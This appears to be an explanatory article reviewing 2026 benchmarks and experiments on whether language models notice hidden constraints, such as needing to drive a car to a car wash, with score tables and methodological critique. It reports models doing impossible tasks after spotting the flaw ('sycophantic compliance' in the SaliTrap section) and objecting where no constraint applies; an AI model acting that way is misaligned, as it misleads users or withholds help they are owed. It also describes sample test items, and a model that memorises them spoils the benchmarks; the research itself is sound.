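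Tang sent the questions to eight models without a system prompt and had another model grade the replies against an answer key. The first column of figures gives the share of all replies that were right, and the second gives the share of questions each model got right on every repeat.

| Model | Replies right | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
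| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had almost the same accuracy, but Haiku was less consistent. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it gives each model's total out of 300, which means three runs for each of the 100 questions. The category scores also fit three runs. "Every time" therefore seems to mean three times out of three, which is much easier to achieve than Opper's ten out of ten.

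The category closest to the car wash question tied for hardest, with an average score of 40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of it right. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 73%. It had answered the car wash question correctly in all of Opper's runs, but that success evidently didn't carry over to every similar question. The samples are small. With five questions and three runs, each model gave 15 replies per category, so one reply is worth 6.7 percentage points. Extended thinking appeared to raise GPT-5.4's score in this category by 13.3 points (two replies) and lower Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7 points (one reply).

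The overall scores are a poor measure of how models handle missing facts, because the categories test very different skills. The easiest, at 95%, is about exponential growth, where the difficulty is mostly mathematical. Another, "default assumption hijack", has an average score of 51.7% and penalizes models for filling a gap with a stereotype, such as assuming that a surgeon is a man. A model that fills in whatever is typical could do well on the questions about boats and cars but badly on the one about the surgeon.

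Tang also translated the benchmark into Chinese, and average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so quirks of English wording are unlikely to be the main problem. However, every model got three of the English questions wrong in every run. The models may share a weakness, or the expected answers may be debatable. A human baseline would have helped to settle this, but *BrainBench* doesn't have one.

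### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench, an older benchmark, does have a human baseline. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, the questions cover space and time, social intelligence, and trick wording. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* lists 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The standard prompt encourages models to reason step by step and tells them they always pick "the most realistic answer". Unlike Opper's prompt, this nudges them toward common sense.

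Random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, so the wrong options probably misled it, much as the short distance misled models in the car wash test.

The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, describes them as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics who each answered 25 randomly selected questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, but differences between the nine people could make it larger.

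Models started far below the human baseline. In the SimpleBench site's first comparison of people with 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 81.9%, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on benchmark rankings, but this was still below the human baseline, according to SimpleBench. In the scores Tabbit collected on September 8, Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) were above the human baseline, and GPT-6 Astra (83.6%) was almost level with it.

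The baseline comes from nine people, so a lead of three points could easily be chance. The rise from 41.7% to more than 80% is far too large to be chance.

### When the question becomes famous

A score can also rise because models have been exposed to the questions before, which researchers call contamination. The car wash question is especially prone to it because thousands of people discussed the question and its answer online. In February, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered "drive" in four of Opper's ten repeats, and based those answers on the argument about calories and emissions. In Opper's later run, it explained that the car has to be present and attributed this reasoning to the "AI car wash test". The reply contained citation markers, so the model probably retrieved the explanation from the web.

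A model without web access could have learned the same explanation in training, and readers might not be able to tell from its reply. The GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 families came out after the question went viral. No one seems to have published a run of the original question on them comparable to Opper's. A perfect score would now be hard to interpret, because the model could have worked out that the car must come along or remembered that the answer to this puzzle is "drive".

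One precaution is to keep the questions secret so that developers don't train models on them. On an early version of the SimpleBench site, its creator, Philip, described the questions as fully private, but the project has since released a public question set. Tang made the *BrainBench* questions public, so developers may have trained newer models on them, deliberately or not.

Another precaution is to write new questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by AI models and wrote questions that test similar skills. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, easy for people without special expertise, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original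 question and three variations that change things like the wording, the objects or the layout.

On a single try, the top five of the 18 models tested got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). So the strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail a new easy question, but they still fail often enough that repeated tries and variations reveal it.

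This is only indirect evidence about hidden constraints. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Only four of the 136 families test common-sense and physical reasoning, the category most like the car wash question, so a model could fail all four and still score 97%.

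## Experiments that add context to a failed question

Opper tested different models with the same prompt, while Jo, an independent researcher, kept the question fixed and varied the text around it. Jo's program for coaching people during job interviews, InterviewMate, had answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its prompt was responsible.

### Facts about the car, or a procedure for answering

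Jo used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the distance as 100 meters. The added text came in four pieces:

- a role, which casts the model as an expert adviser on practical decisions
- a profile of the user, Sarah, who is at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway
- a procedure called STAR, borrowed from interview coaching, in which the model sets out the Situation, the Task, the Action and the Result in that order
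- background of the kind a program might look up, such as that the car needs washing after a road trip

Jo ran each of six combinations 20 times. Whenever the first answer was wrong or unclear, Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| Text added to the question | Right at first | Corrected after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
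| Role and profile | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All four pieces | 20 of 20 | No failures |

The profile rules out the car already being at the wash, but Sonnet 4.5 still got 14 of 20 wrong with it. So missing information about the asker explains only a minority of the failures on this question. But neither the profile nor any of the other pieces Jo tested stated the hidden constraint that the car has to be at the wash.

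The follow-up question comes closest to doing that. It nearly gives away the answer by pointing directly at the problem with walking, and without STAR, Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases. The model could evidently connect the car to the car wash once the question drew attention to the problem.

STAR produced 17 right answers to the profile's 6, although it added no facts about Sarah, cars or car washes. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Jo attributes it to the Task step. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text so far, including the model's own words. In all 17 right answers, the model had stated the task with the car as the main subject, as in "Get your car to the car wash." In the three wrong ones, it had built the task around the person, as in "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently."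 Stating the task in terms of the car in effect adds the missing context to the prompt. Driving is then the natural continuation, because a walk doesn't move the car.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation within 20 answers. The wording of the task may have produced the answer, or the model may already have been leaning toward that answer when it worded the task. Jo could have tested which was true by writing the task line in advance and letting the model continue from there. Jo also didn't compare STAR with other procedures, such as a plain request to reason step by step.

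Reply length is probably not the explanation. Sonnet 4.5 took a median of 4.6 seconds to reply to the bare question, 7.6 seconds with only the role, and 7.9 seconds with STAR. So the model wrote about as much with the role as with STAR, but it never answered correctly with only the role.

Smaller differences in the table mean little. Jo credits the profile with a gain of 10 percentage points over STAR alone and the looked-up background with another 5, but those gains amount to only two more correct answers and one more, respectively. Jo also argues that a model is less likely to change its answer after laying out a structured case for walking, but the evidence is only four failures with STAR.

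A program scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "should drive". Its first version searched for the single words "walk" and "drive", so it classed every answer that discussed both options as ambiguous. The revised version handles clear recommendations well enough, but it may misclassify an answer that recommends walking over first and fetching the car later.

### The same procedure inside a working product

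Two weeks later, Jo (2026) reported a much less encouraging result in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. Jo used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested STAR in both the original prompt of about ten lines and the prompt InterviewMate actually used, which had grown to more than 60 lines.

With the short prompt, Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 further trials. With the long prompt, which contained the same four STAR steps, it got 0 of 20 right with one job candidate's description and 6 of 20 with another's. Jo ran all these trials without extended thinking. Jo never gave Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score came from STAR and how much from the newer model.

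Jo blames the long prompt's instruction to "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which Jo thinks pushed the model to state a conclusion before working through the steps. In a separate manual test, for example, an answer opened with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four STAR steps, noted that the car has to be driven there because it is the thing being washed, and finished by recommending that the user drive. If the Task step helps by influencing the text that follows it, it can't improve a conclusion the model has already written.

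Several other features of the long prompt could have had the same effect. It casts the model as a candidate in a job interview, requires exact numbers, and asks for most answers to be 30 to 60 words long, which leaves little room for four steps. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time, move STAR to a different place or try prompts of intermediate length. The result does show that the test setup can undo a fix that looks perfect in isolation. It also led Jo to correct the first paper. InterviewMate's original "drive", the observation behind the whole project, probably came from the user profile loaded at the time, not from STAR.

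In the follow-up, Jo also counted how many answers mentioned that the car has to be at the wash. For the candidate whose prompt led to six right answers in 20 trials, seven answers mentioned it, but only two of those seven were also right. Four answers recommended driving without stating the constraint, and five stated it without clearly recommending driving. By this count, nearly half of the answers had either the right recommendation or the reason for it, but not both, though the phrase-matching may have missed some mentions.

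### Requests that nobody could carry out

Both of Jo's studies depend on a single question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that resemble ordinary planning problems but rest on something impossible. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using a funnel whose outlet must stay open, and the user asks how many trips this takes and what they cost. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out.

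The requests contain six numbers on average, none of which affects whether the plan can work. They act as surface cues, like the 50 meters in the car wash question, because a model may respond to them by calculating. The car wash question includes one option that works, but in SaliTrap the only right response is to object.

A judge model sorted each response into one of five categories:

- Strict pass: the response identifies the problem at once and declines the task for a sound reason.
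- Sycophantic compliance: it identifies the problem early but does the calculation or writes the plan anyway.
- CoT hijacked: it gets absorbed in the numbers and notices the problem only later. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning.)
- Hard fail: it never raises the problem.
- Refusal: it declines without showing any understanding of what is wrong.

Of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with strict passes on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 41% and 46%, and the other eight scored between 9% and 28%. The models also failed in different ways. GLM-5.1 identified the problem early but went ahead anyway in 44.0% of its responses, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.1% and mostly failed without any early objection.

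"Sycophantic compliance" is a harsh name for some of these responses. In one SaliTrap question, a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A useful reply could say that the store won't take the tokens and then give the total to pay in cash. A worse reply would say the same about the tokens but still calculate the change as though they were money. Wu and colleagues intended to penalize only results that assume the impossible premise. But the judge's instructions describe the category as spotting the problem early and then proceeding with lengthy computation or planning, which could include some helpful answers.

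The scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a request only if a model had failed it during construction. When a model passed a naturally worded request, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote it to hide the problem better. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the responses at this stage. The models that attempted the requests during construction were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all four were among the 12 models tested later. The ranking is therefore hard to interpret too, because some models faced requests selected because those models had failed them.

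### What happened when the models got a second chance

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models already had the relevant knowledge. For each of four models, they took every request that had produced a response labeled as sycophantic compliance and gave it to the same model again in three ways.

The soft hint was a note before the request, warning that it might contain an impossible premise and asking the model to first judge in one sentence whether it did. In the second version, which revealed the trap, the note said that the request did contain an impossible premise and told the model to identify and explain it instead of doing the task. The third version, a context-free probe, left out the request and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the underlying fact was realistic, and why.

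The first column of figures in this table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of each model's failures Wu and colleagues re-asked. The last three columns give the share of those that became strict passes.

| Model | Share of failures re-asked | Soft hint | Trap revealed | Context-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 56% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
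| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' common sense was suppressed rather than absent. This is almost true by definition for the re-asked cases, because in those the model had already mentioned the problem. Whether the conclusion also holds for the hard fails is unclear, because the model never mentioned the problem in those cases, may not have known about it, and wasn't asked again. More than three quarters of the failures by Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 were left out of the experiment.

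The high conversion rates also depend on how much of the answer the new prompts revealed. When a prompt reveals the trap, the model learns that the task is impossible and that it shouldn't attempt it. It then only has to find the faulty premise and explain it, which takes some knowledge but not the judgment that the original request tested. The probe may reveal even more. Wu and colleagues describe the statement in it as a statement of the impossibility, and their examples include "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water". A model asked whether that sentence is realistic can find the answer in the sentence itself.

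The soft hint is more informative because it leaves open whether anything is wrong. It did about as well as the full reveal for three of the models, but much worse for Claude Opus 4.6.

Wu and colleagues also tried three general instructions on all 1,145 requests, which avoids the selection problem. GLM-5.1's strict pass rate rose from 25.9% to between 43.8% and 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 13.4% to between 32.1% and 42.5%. The gains are large, but well short of what the re-asked cases suggest. GLM-5.1 would have reached about 70% if it had kept its original passes and converted 98.8% of its sycophantic responses into passes.

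The instruction to give a verdict on feasibility first helped least. It cut GLM-5.1's hard fails to 0.2%, but more than half of the responses still weren't strict passes. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes gave the verdict as a formality and then didn't use it in the rest of its answer. Writing the key judgment first didn't reliably make the model act on it, which complicates Jo's account of STAR.

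None of these tests included matched requests that could be carried out, such as moving the sand with a bucket. A model that called every plan impossible and made up a decent reason would have scored very well. The published scores would rise whether the warnings made the models more careful or made them object more often to everything.

### Guessing where a user is from, and answering accordingly

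In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested models on questions whose right answer changes with the context. A user chats with a model about a picture and then asks for a measurement, for example the temperature on a thermometer. The conversation contains clues to the user's country, such as a phone number in the French format or the name of a shop. The model should use these clues to answer a French user in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. Miao and colleagues graded only the unit, so misreading the thermometer didn't count against the model.

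They wrote each conversation once, then filled in the clues for up to ten countries, which gave 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. They asked the models where the user was from and, separately, the user's own question. This separates having the information from using it much more cleanly than the SaliTrap experiment does, because every conversation gets both tests, not just those in which the model had already shown awareness.

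Without any clue, the models could rarely name the country, but they got 30% to 60% of the units right by guessing. A single clue raised their success at naming the country to around 80%, while the accuracy of their answers rose much more slowly. With two clues, they identified the country almost perfectly, but their answers were still right less often. The prompt told them to fit the answer to the user's cultural background, so they didn't have to work out that the background mattered.

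When the user wrote "I am from France", or named another country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama, so stating the country helped even though the models could already infer it. With a further instruction to work out the user's background step by step before answering, the best models did at least as well on their answers as on guessing the country, while smaller models still had a noticeable gap. Like STAR, this instruction had the model write down an intermediate step, but it also told the model which fact mattered.

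The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model can get many units right by default. Most of the ten countries use the metric system. Based on the size of each category, a model that always answered in metric units and dollars would get about 74% of the units right, so raw accuracy overstates how often a model uses the clues. Prices are a better test because each of the ten countries has its own currency. In a small trial, Miao and colleagues translated some of the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. One model could easily tell the user's country from the language, but it still gave 29% of the prices in dollars when it had no other clue.

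People did well on the same task. Miao and colleagues recruited annotators who had lived in the relevant countries and asked them to answer in the chatbot's place. The researchers excluded those who hadn't understood or attempted the task, and the rest chose the right unit 91% of the time. So the clues were clear enough to act on, at least for someone who knew the country.

Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Larger models had smaller gaps when they reasoned step by step, so the strongest current models may do considerably better. Choosing the wrong unit is also a milder failure than leaving the car at home, because a temperature in Celsius is still correct, though inconvenient for an American.

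### Having a fact and using it

Sonnet 4.5 had the car's location in its prompt and recommended walking anyway. GLM-5.1 pointed out that a plan was impossible and then drew up the plan. The models in the unit test could name the user's country but answered as if they didn't know it. In all three studies, having a fact was not enough to make a model use it, whether the fact came from training, the prompt or the model's own inference.

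Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with a different method in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*. They collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions, most of them written by students. One includes the false claim that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same thing, and then asks about enthalpy. GPT-4 answered the part about enthalpy and ignored the false claim, although it identified the mistake when asked whether the question had a problem. Overall, it pointed out 34.9% of the flaws when only asked to answer, 48.6% when the prompt also invited it to report problems, and 88.1% when asked directly whether there was a problem. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 10.8%, 40.1% and 95.0%. These are old models, and newer ones may check questions more often without being asked.

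The gap also appears when researchers look inside a model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a test of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical cases, some of them hazardous. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These two figures measure different things, and a classifier may find information that the model can't use, so the paper oversimplifies when it treats the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

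A model's failure is harder to defend when the model has the necessary knowledge in front of it. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) started from Korean exam questions and wrote 287 new ones that need the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. The model has to judge whether a case meets a rule's condition, or which of several competing rules governs it, where an easier question would make the link between rule and case explicit. Among three Korean models, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3% of errors on the original questions and 76.9% on the new ones. Failures persisted even when the prompt supplied the required knowledge. As with SaliTrap, the construction favored failure, since the automatic screening kept only questions that a weaker model got wrong. But the result shows that a model can still fail to apply facts it has been given.

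Even when added text improves the answers, the model may not have reasoned about the constraint. In most of these experiments, the right response is always the same. It is "drive" in Jo's studies, and an objection in SaliTrap and the flawed science questions. Text that merely makes a model more likely to give that response will therefore raise its score.

Judging by Jo's own numbers, this can happen with text that has nothing to do with cars. In the follow-up, replacing one job candidate's career history with another's raised the score from 0 to 6 right answers out of 20. In the first study, adding the profile with the Honda in the driveway had raised it by the same amount. The models and the surrounding prompts were different, so the match is partly a coincidence. But if changing the career history can add six right answers, the six added with the Honda profile are weak evidence that Sonnet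 4.5 used the car's location.

*The Model Says Walk* uses an irrelevant clause as its control. This control wouldn't detect a hint that makes a model object to everything, because such a hint works through its content. Detecting it requires testing the hint on requests that are possible to carry out, and on trips to the car wash that don't require the car.

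## Experiments that remove the hidden constraint

Suppose someone wants to buy a gift card at a car wash 50 meters away. The car can stay at home, so the sensible answer is to walk. This question can distinguish between two models that both answer "drive" to the original question. If a model recommends driving to a wash because the car has to be there, it should switch to "walk" for the gift card. If it favors driving whenever a question offers both options, it will still answer "drive".

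*The Model Says Walk*, a study led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, centers on this comparison, whereas Jo's car wash experiments and SaliTrap included no version in which the opposite response was right. The Carnegie Mellon team released the study in March 2026 and had rewritten most of it by September, withdrawing or weakening several of the early results.

### Scoring a pair of questions

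Each scenario offers an action that the hidden constraint requires, such as driving, and one that the surface cue suggests, such as walking. The team writes the scenario as a minimal pair. In the active version the constraint applies. In the removed version one fact is different, so the constraint doesn't apply and the other action is right. Let pA be how often a model chooses the constraint's action in the active version, and pR how often it chooses the same action in the removed version. The team then defines four measures:

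- Selectivity: S = pA − pR
- Over-activation: pR, acting on a constraint that doesn't apply
- Under-activation: 1 − pA, missing a constraint that does apply
- Balanced accuracy: [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2, which equals (1 + S) / 2

A benchmark that contains only active questions reports pA as its accuracy. Subtracting balanced accuracy shows how far that number flatters a model:

pA − [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = [pR − (1 − pA)] / 2

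Ordinary accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between over-activation and under-activation. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint's action in every question where the constraint was active (pA = 1.00) and in 18% of those where it was removed (pR = 0.18). Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91, so ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by 0.09, half its over-activation rate. The table compares it with three strategies that ignore the constraint.

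| Strategy or model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

Ordinary accuracy ranges from 0% to 100% across the three strategies, although none of them pays any attention to the constraint.

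Balanced accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but for the user they often aren't. Someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to get their car washed has to go back for the car. A developer could reasonably prefer a model that errs on the side of driving. Selectivity is still the better measure of whether the answer depends on the constraint, whichever mistakes the developer would rather tolerate.

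### Where the method comes from

Researchers were comparing near-identical questions long before the car wash episode. The Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, are pairs of sentences where a small change in wording changes what a pronoun refers to. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general method for building benchmarks. They worried that people who write test questions leave patterns in them that let a model score well by following simple rules.

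A contrast set starts from one existing question, the pivot, and adds close variants, usually with a different right answer. For example, a true statement about two chow dogs facing each other becomes false if an editor changes the dogs to cats, or two to three. The variants keep the pivot's accidental features, so a model that relies on those features will get some of them wrong. Formally, a contrast set for a question x is a sample from

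{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the right answer to the variant x′, d measures how different two questions are, and ε sets how different they may be. In practice, Gardner and colleagues left the choice of variants to experts. They call a model consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. When they built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, performance fell by up to 25%.

Gardner and colleagues also advise against using a model's failures to choose the variants, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. SaliTrap did use model failures to select its requests. *The Model Says Walk* avoided this in its strictest test by fixing the questions before running any model on them.

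Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model doesn't distinguish the cases correctly, but a pass can't prove that it does, because nobody can write every variant. One of the pairs in *The Model Says Walk* differs only in whether an object is a couch or a lamp. A model could get both versions right without working out what one person can carry, because the word "couch" often appears near words about trucks and movers.

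### Changing the distance little by little

A pair compares only two points, but the team could also vary the surface cue continuously. It used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it could read the exact probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive". Five were Qwen models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

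The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A positive score means "walk" is more probable, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The team also asked about filling the tank at a gas station and replacing a flat tire at a tire shop. Across all three errands, these six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right.

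The team then tested the car wash question at 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, and did the same with a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A car has to be at the car wash to be washed, whatever the distance, so the team reasoned that the car wash scores would form a flat line on the "drive" side if this constraint decided the answer.

No model's car wash scores stayed the same at every distance. For the coffee shop, the scores followed an S-shaped curve, from a strong preference for walking at short distances to a preference for driving at long ones. The car wash curve had much the same shape in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 points depending on the model. Each model behaved as if it started with a preference for walking that fades with distance and subtracted a fixed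 amount for the constraint. Suppose a model's preference for walking 100 meters to a coffee shop is 8 and the deduction is 5. Its score for the car wash is then 3, which still favors walking, so it recommends walking there. The six models that failed did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

GPT-OSS-120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance, but the car wash apparently lowered its preference for walking by the same amount each time, about 2.5. That was enough to make it favor driving because its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away (0.9).

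The switch between 200 meters and 3 kilometers is the most convincing part of this evidence, because a longer distance doesn't make the car more necessary. The shape of the curves is weaker evidence, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, and a model could correctly account for the constraint and still become more confident about driving as the walk gets longer. People might do the same. More than a quarter of respondents in Opper's poll chose to walk 50 meters, and presumably fewer would choose to walk 5 kilometers. A flat line is therefore a demanding standard, and it is debatable whether GPT-OSS-120B, which was right at every distance, should count as failing it.

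The team also took the scores immediately after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning. The curves therefore show the models' first inclination, and a model that reasons first may answer differently.

In further sweeps, the team varied a price and how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.94. But here the deduction was so large that most models were right at every value. A constraint that only shifts the balance can therefore still determine the answer if the shift is large enough.

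### From a broad benchmark to a strict one

The team's larger benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. They combine four kinds of surface cue (closeness, speed, low cost, and a place or service that only sounds right) with five kinds of hidden constraint. In one prompt, the asker wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and wonders whether to carry it alone or hire movers.

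Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. On the 142 questions in which the constraint applied, they were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. In 19 scenarios that came in three cue strengths, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

HOB also includes rewrites without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these, with an average of 73.9%. This result is consistent with over-activation but doesn't establish it, because the rewrites changed too much at once. They differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs passed when the team audited them against the stricter standard it later adopted.

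The team replaced these pairs with CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios. Each scenario has an active version and a removed version, which differ by a single edit to the relevant fact, such as changing "couch" to "lamp". On average, their lengths differ by a quarter of a word.

The team drafted the texts with Claude's help, but people decided which ones to keep and which answers were right. Five raters, from a pool of 22 trained volunteers, judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. They could choose either action or answer "both", "depends" or "neither". A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action, the raters were reasonably confident, and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The original plan also required an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5. The team lowered this to 3 after finding that even the unedited active texts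 averaged 3.96, so some of the questions probably sound slightly unnatural.

Ten models then answered each version seven times in July 2026. They had to choose between two labeled options, and a simple program read the choice, which avoids the judgment calls of grading free text. The forced choice also makes the test less like ordinary advice, because it rules out replies such as "either would be fine" or "how heavy is the lamp?"

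### How ten models did

"Pairs right" in the table is the number of scenarios for which a model's most frequent answer was correct in both versions. This is close to Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 84 |
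| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 41 |
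| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |

Every model over-activated more often than it under-activated, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well all ten performed. The gap ranged from 0.043 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.111 for GPT-5.4 and remained statistically significant for every model after a correction for testing ten models.

All ten models were also clearly sensitive to the constraint. Even Llama 4 Scout, the least selective, chose the constraint's action twice as often when the constraint applied as when it didn't. A model that chose the cautious option only out of habit would have zero selectivity. So most of the right answers on active questions seem to depend on something in the scenario, and habit accounts for a smaller part.

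The ranking changes when the versions with the constraint removed are also scored. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The changes near the top mean little, because Claude led DeepSeek V4 Pro by less than one percentage point in ordinary accuracy and the 95% confidence intervals for their selectivity overlap (0.74 to 0.89 for Claude, 0.82 to 0.92 for V4 Pro). The pairs are more informative about the kind of mistake each model makes. Claude Opus 4.6 over-activated in 19 scenarios and missed the constraint in none. Llama 4 Scout over-activated in 39 and missed the constraint in 19, so it handled fewer than half of the pairs correctly even though it got 80% of active questions right.

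Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters' selectivity of 0.867. The comparison is rough because the human score comes from the same ratings used to select the benchmark's scenarios, and that selection removed scenarios on which people disagreed. At least four of five raters had to agree on both versions of a pair, so the raters' selectivity couldn't have been below 0.60 on any included pair. A fair comparison would need new raters not involved in the selection. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include 0.867, so only the other six models are clearly below it.

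The results cover ten models as their providers served them in July 2026. None of them is from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 families.

### Why the car wash question is a special case

The team also pooled the results from all ten models and broke them down by type of constraint. It calls this analysis exploratory because it wasn't preregistered.

| Type of constraint | Pairs | Constraint's action chosen, active version | Constraint's action chosen, removed version | Selectivity |
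|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | 16 | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.540 |
| Capability: the chosen means has to be able to do the job | 22 | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.718 |
| Validity: a precondition has to hold | 21 | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.781 |
| Scope: the service has to offer what the person needs | 24 | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.782 |
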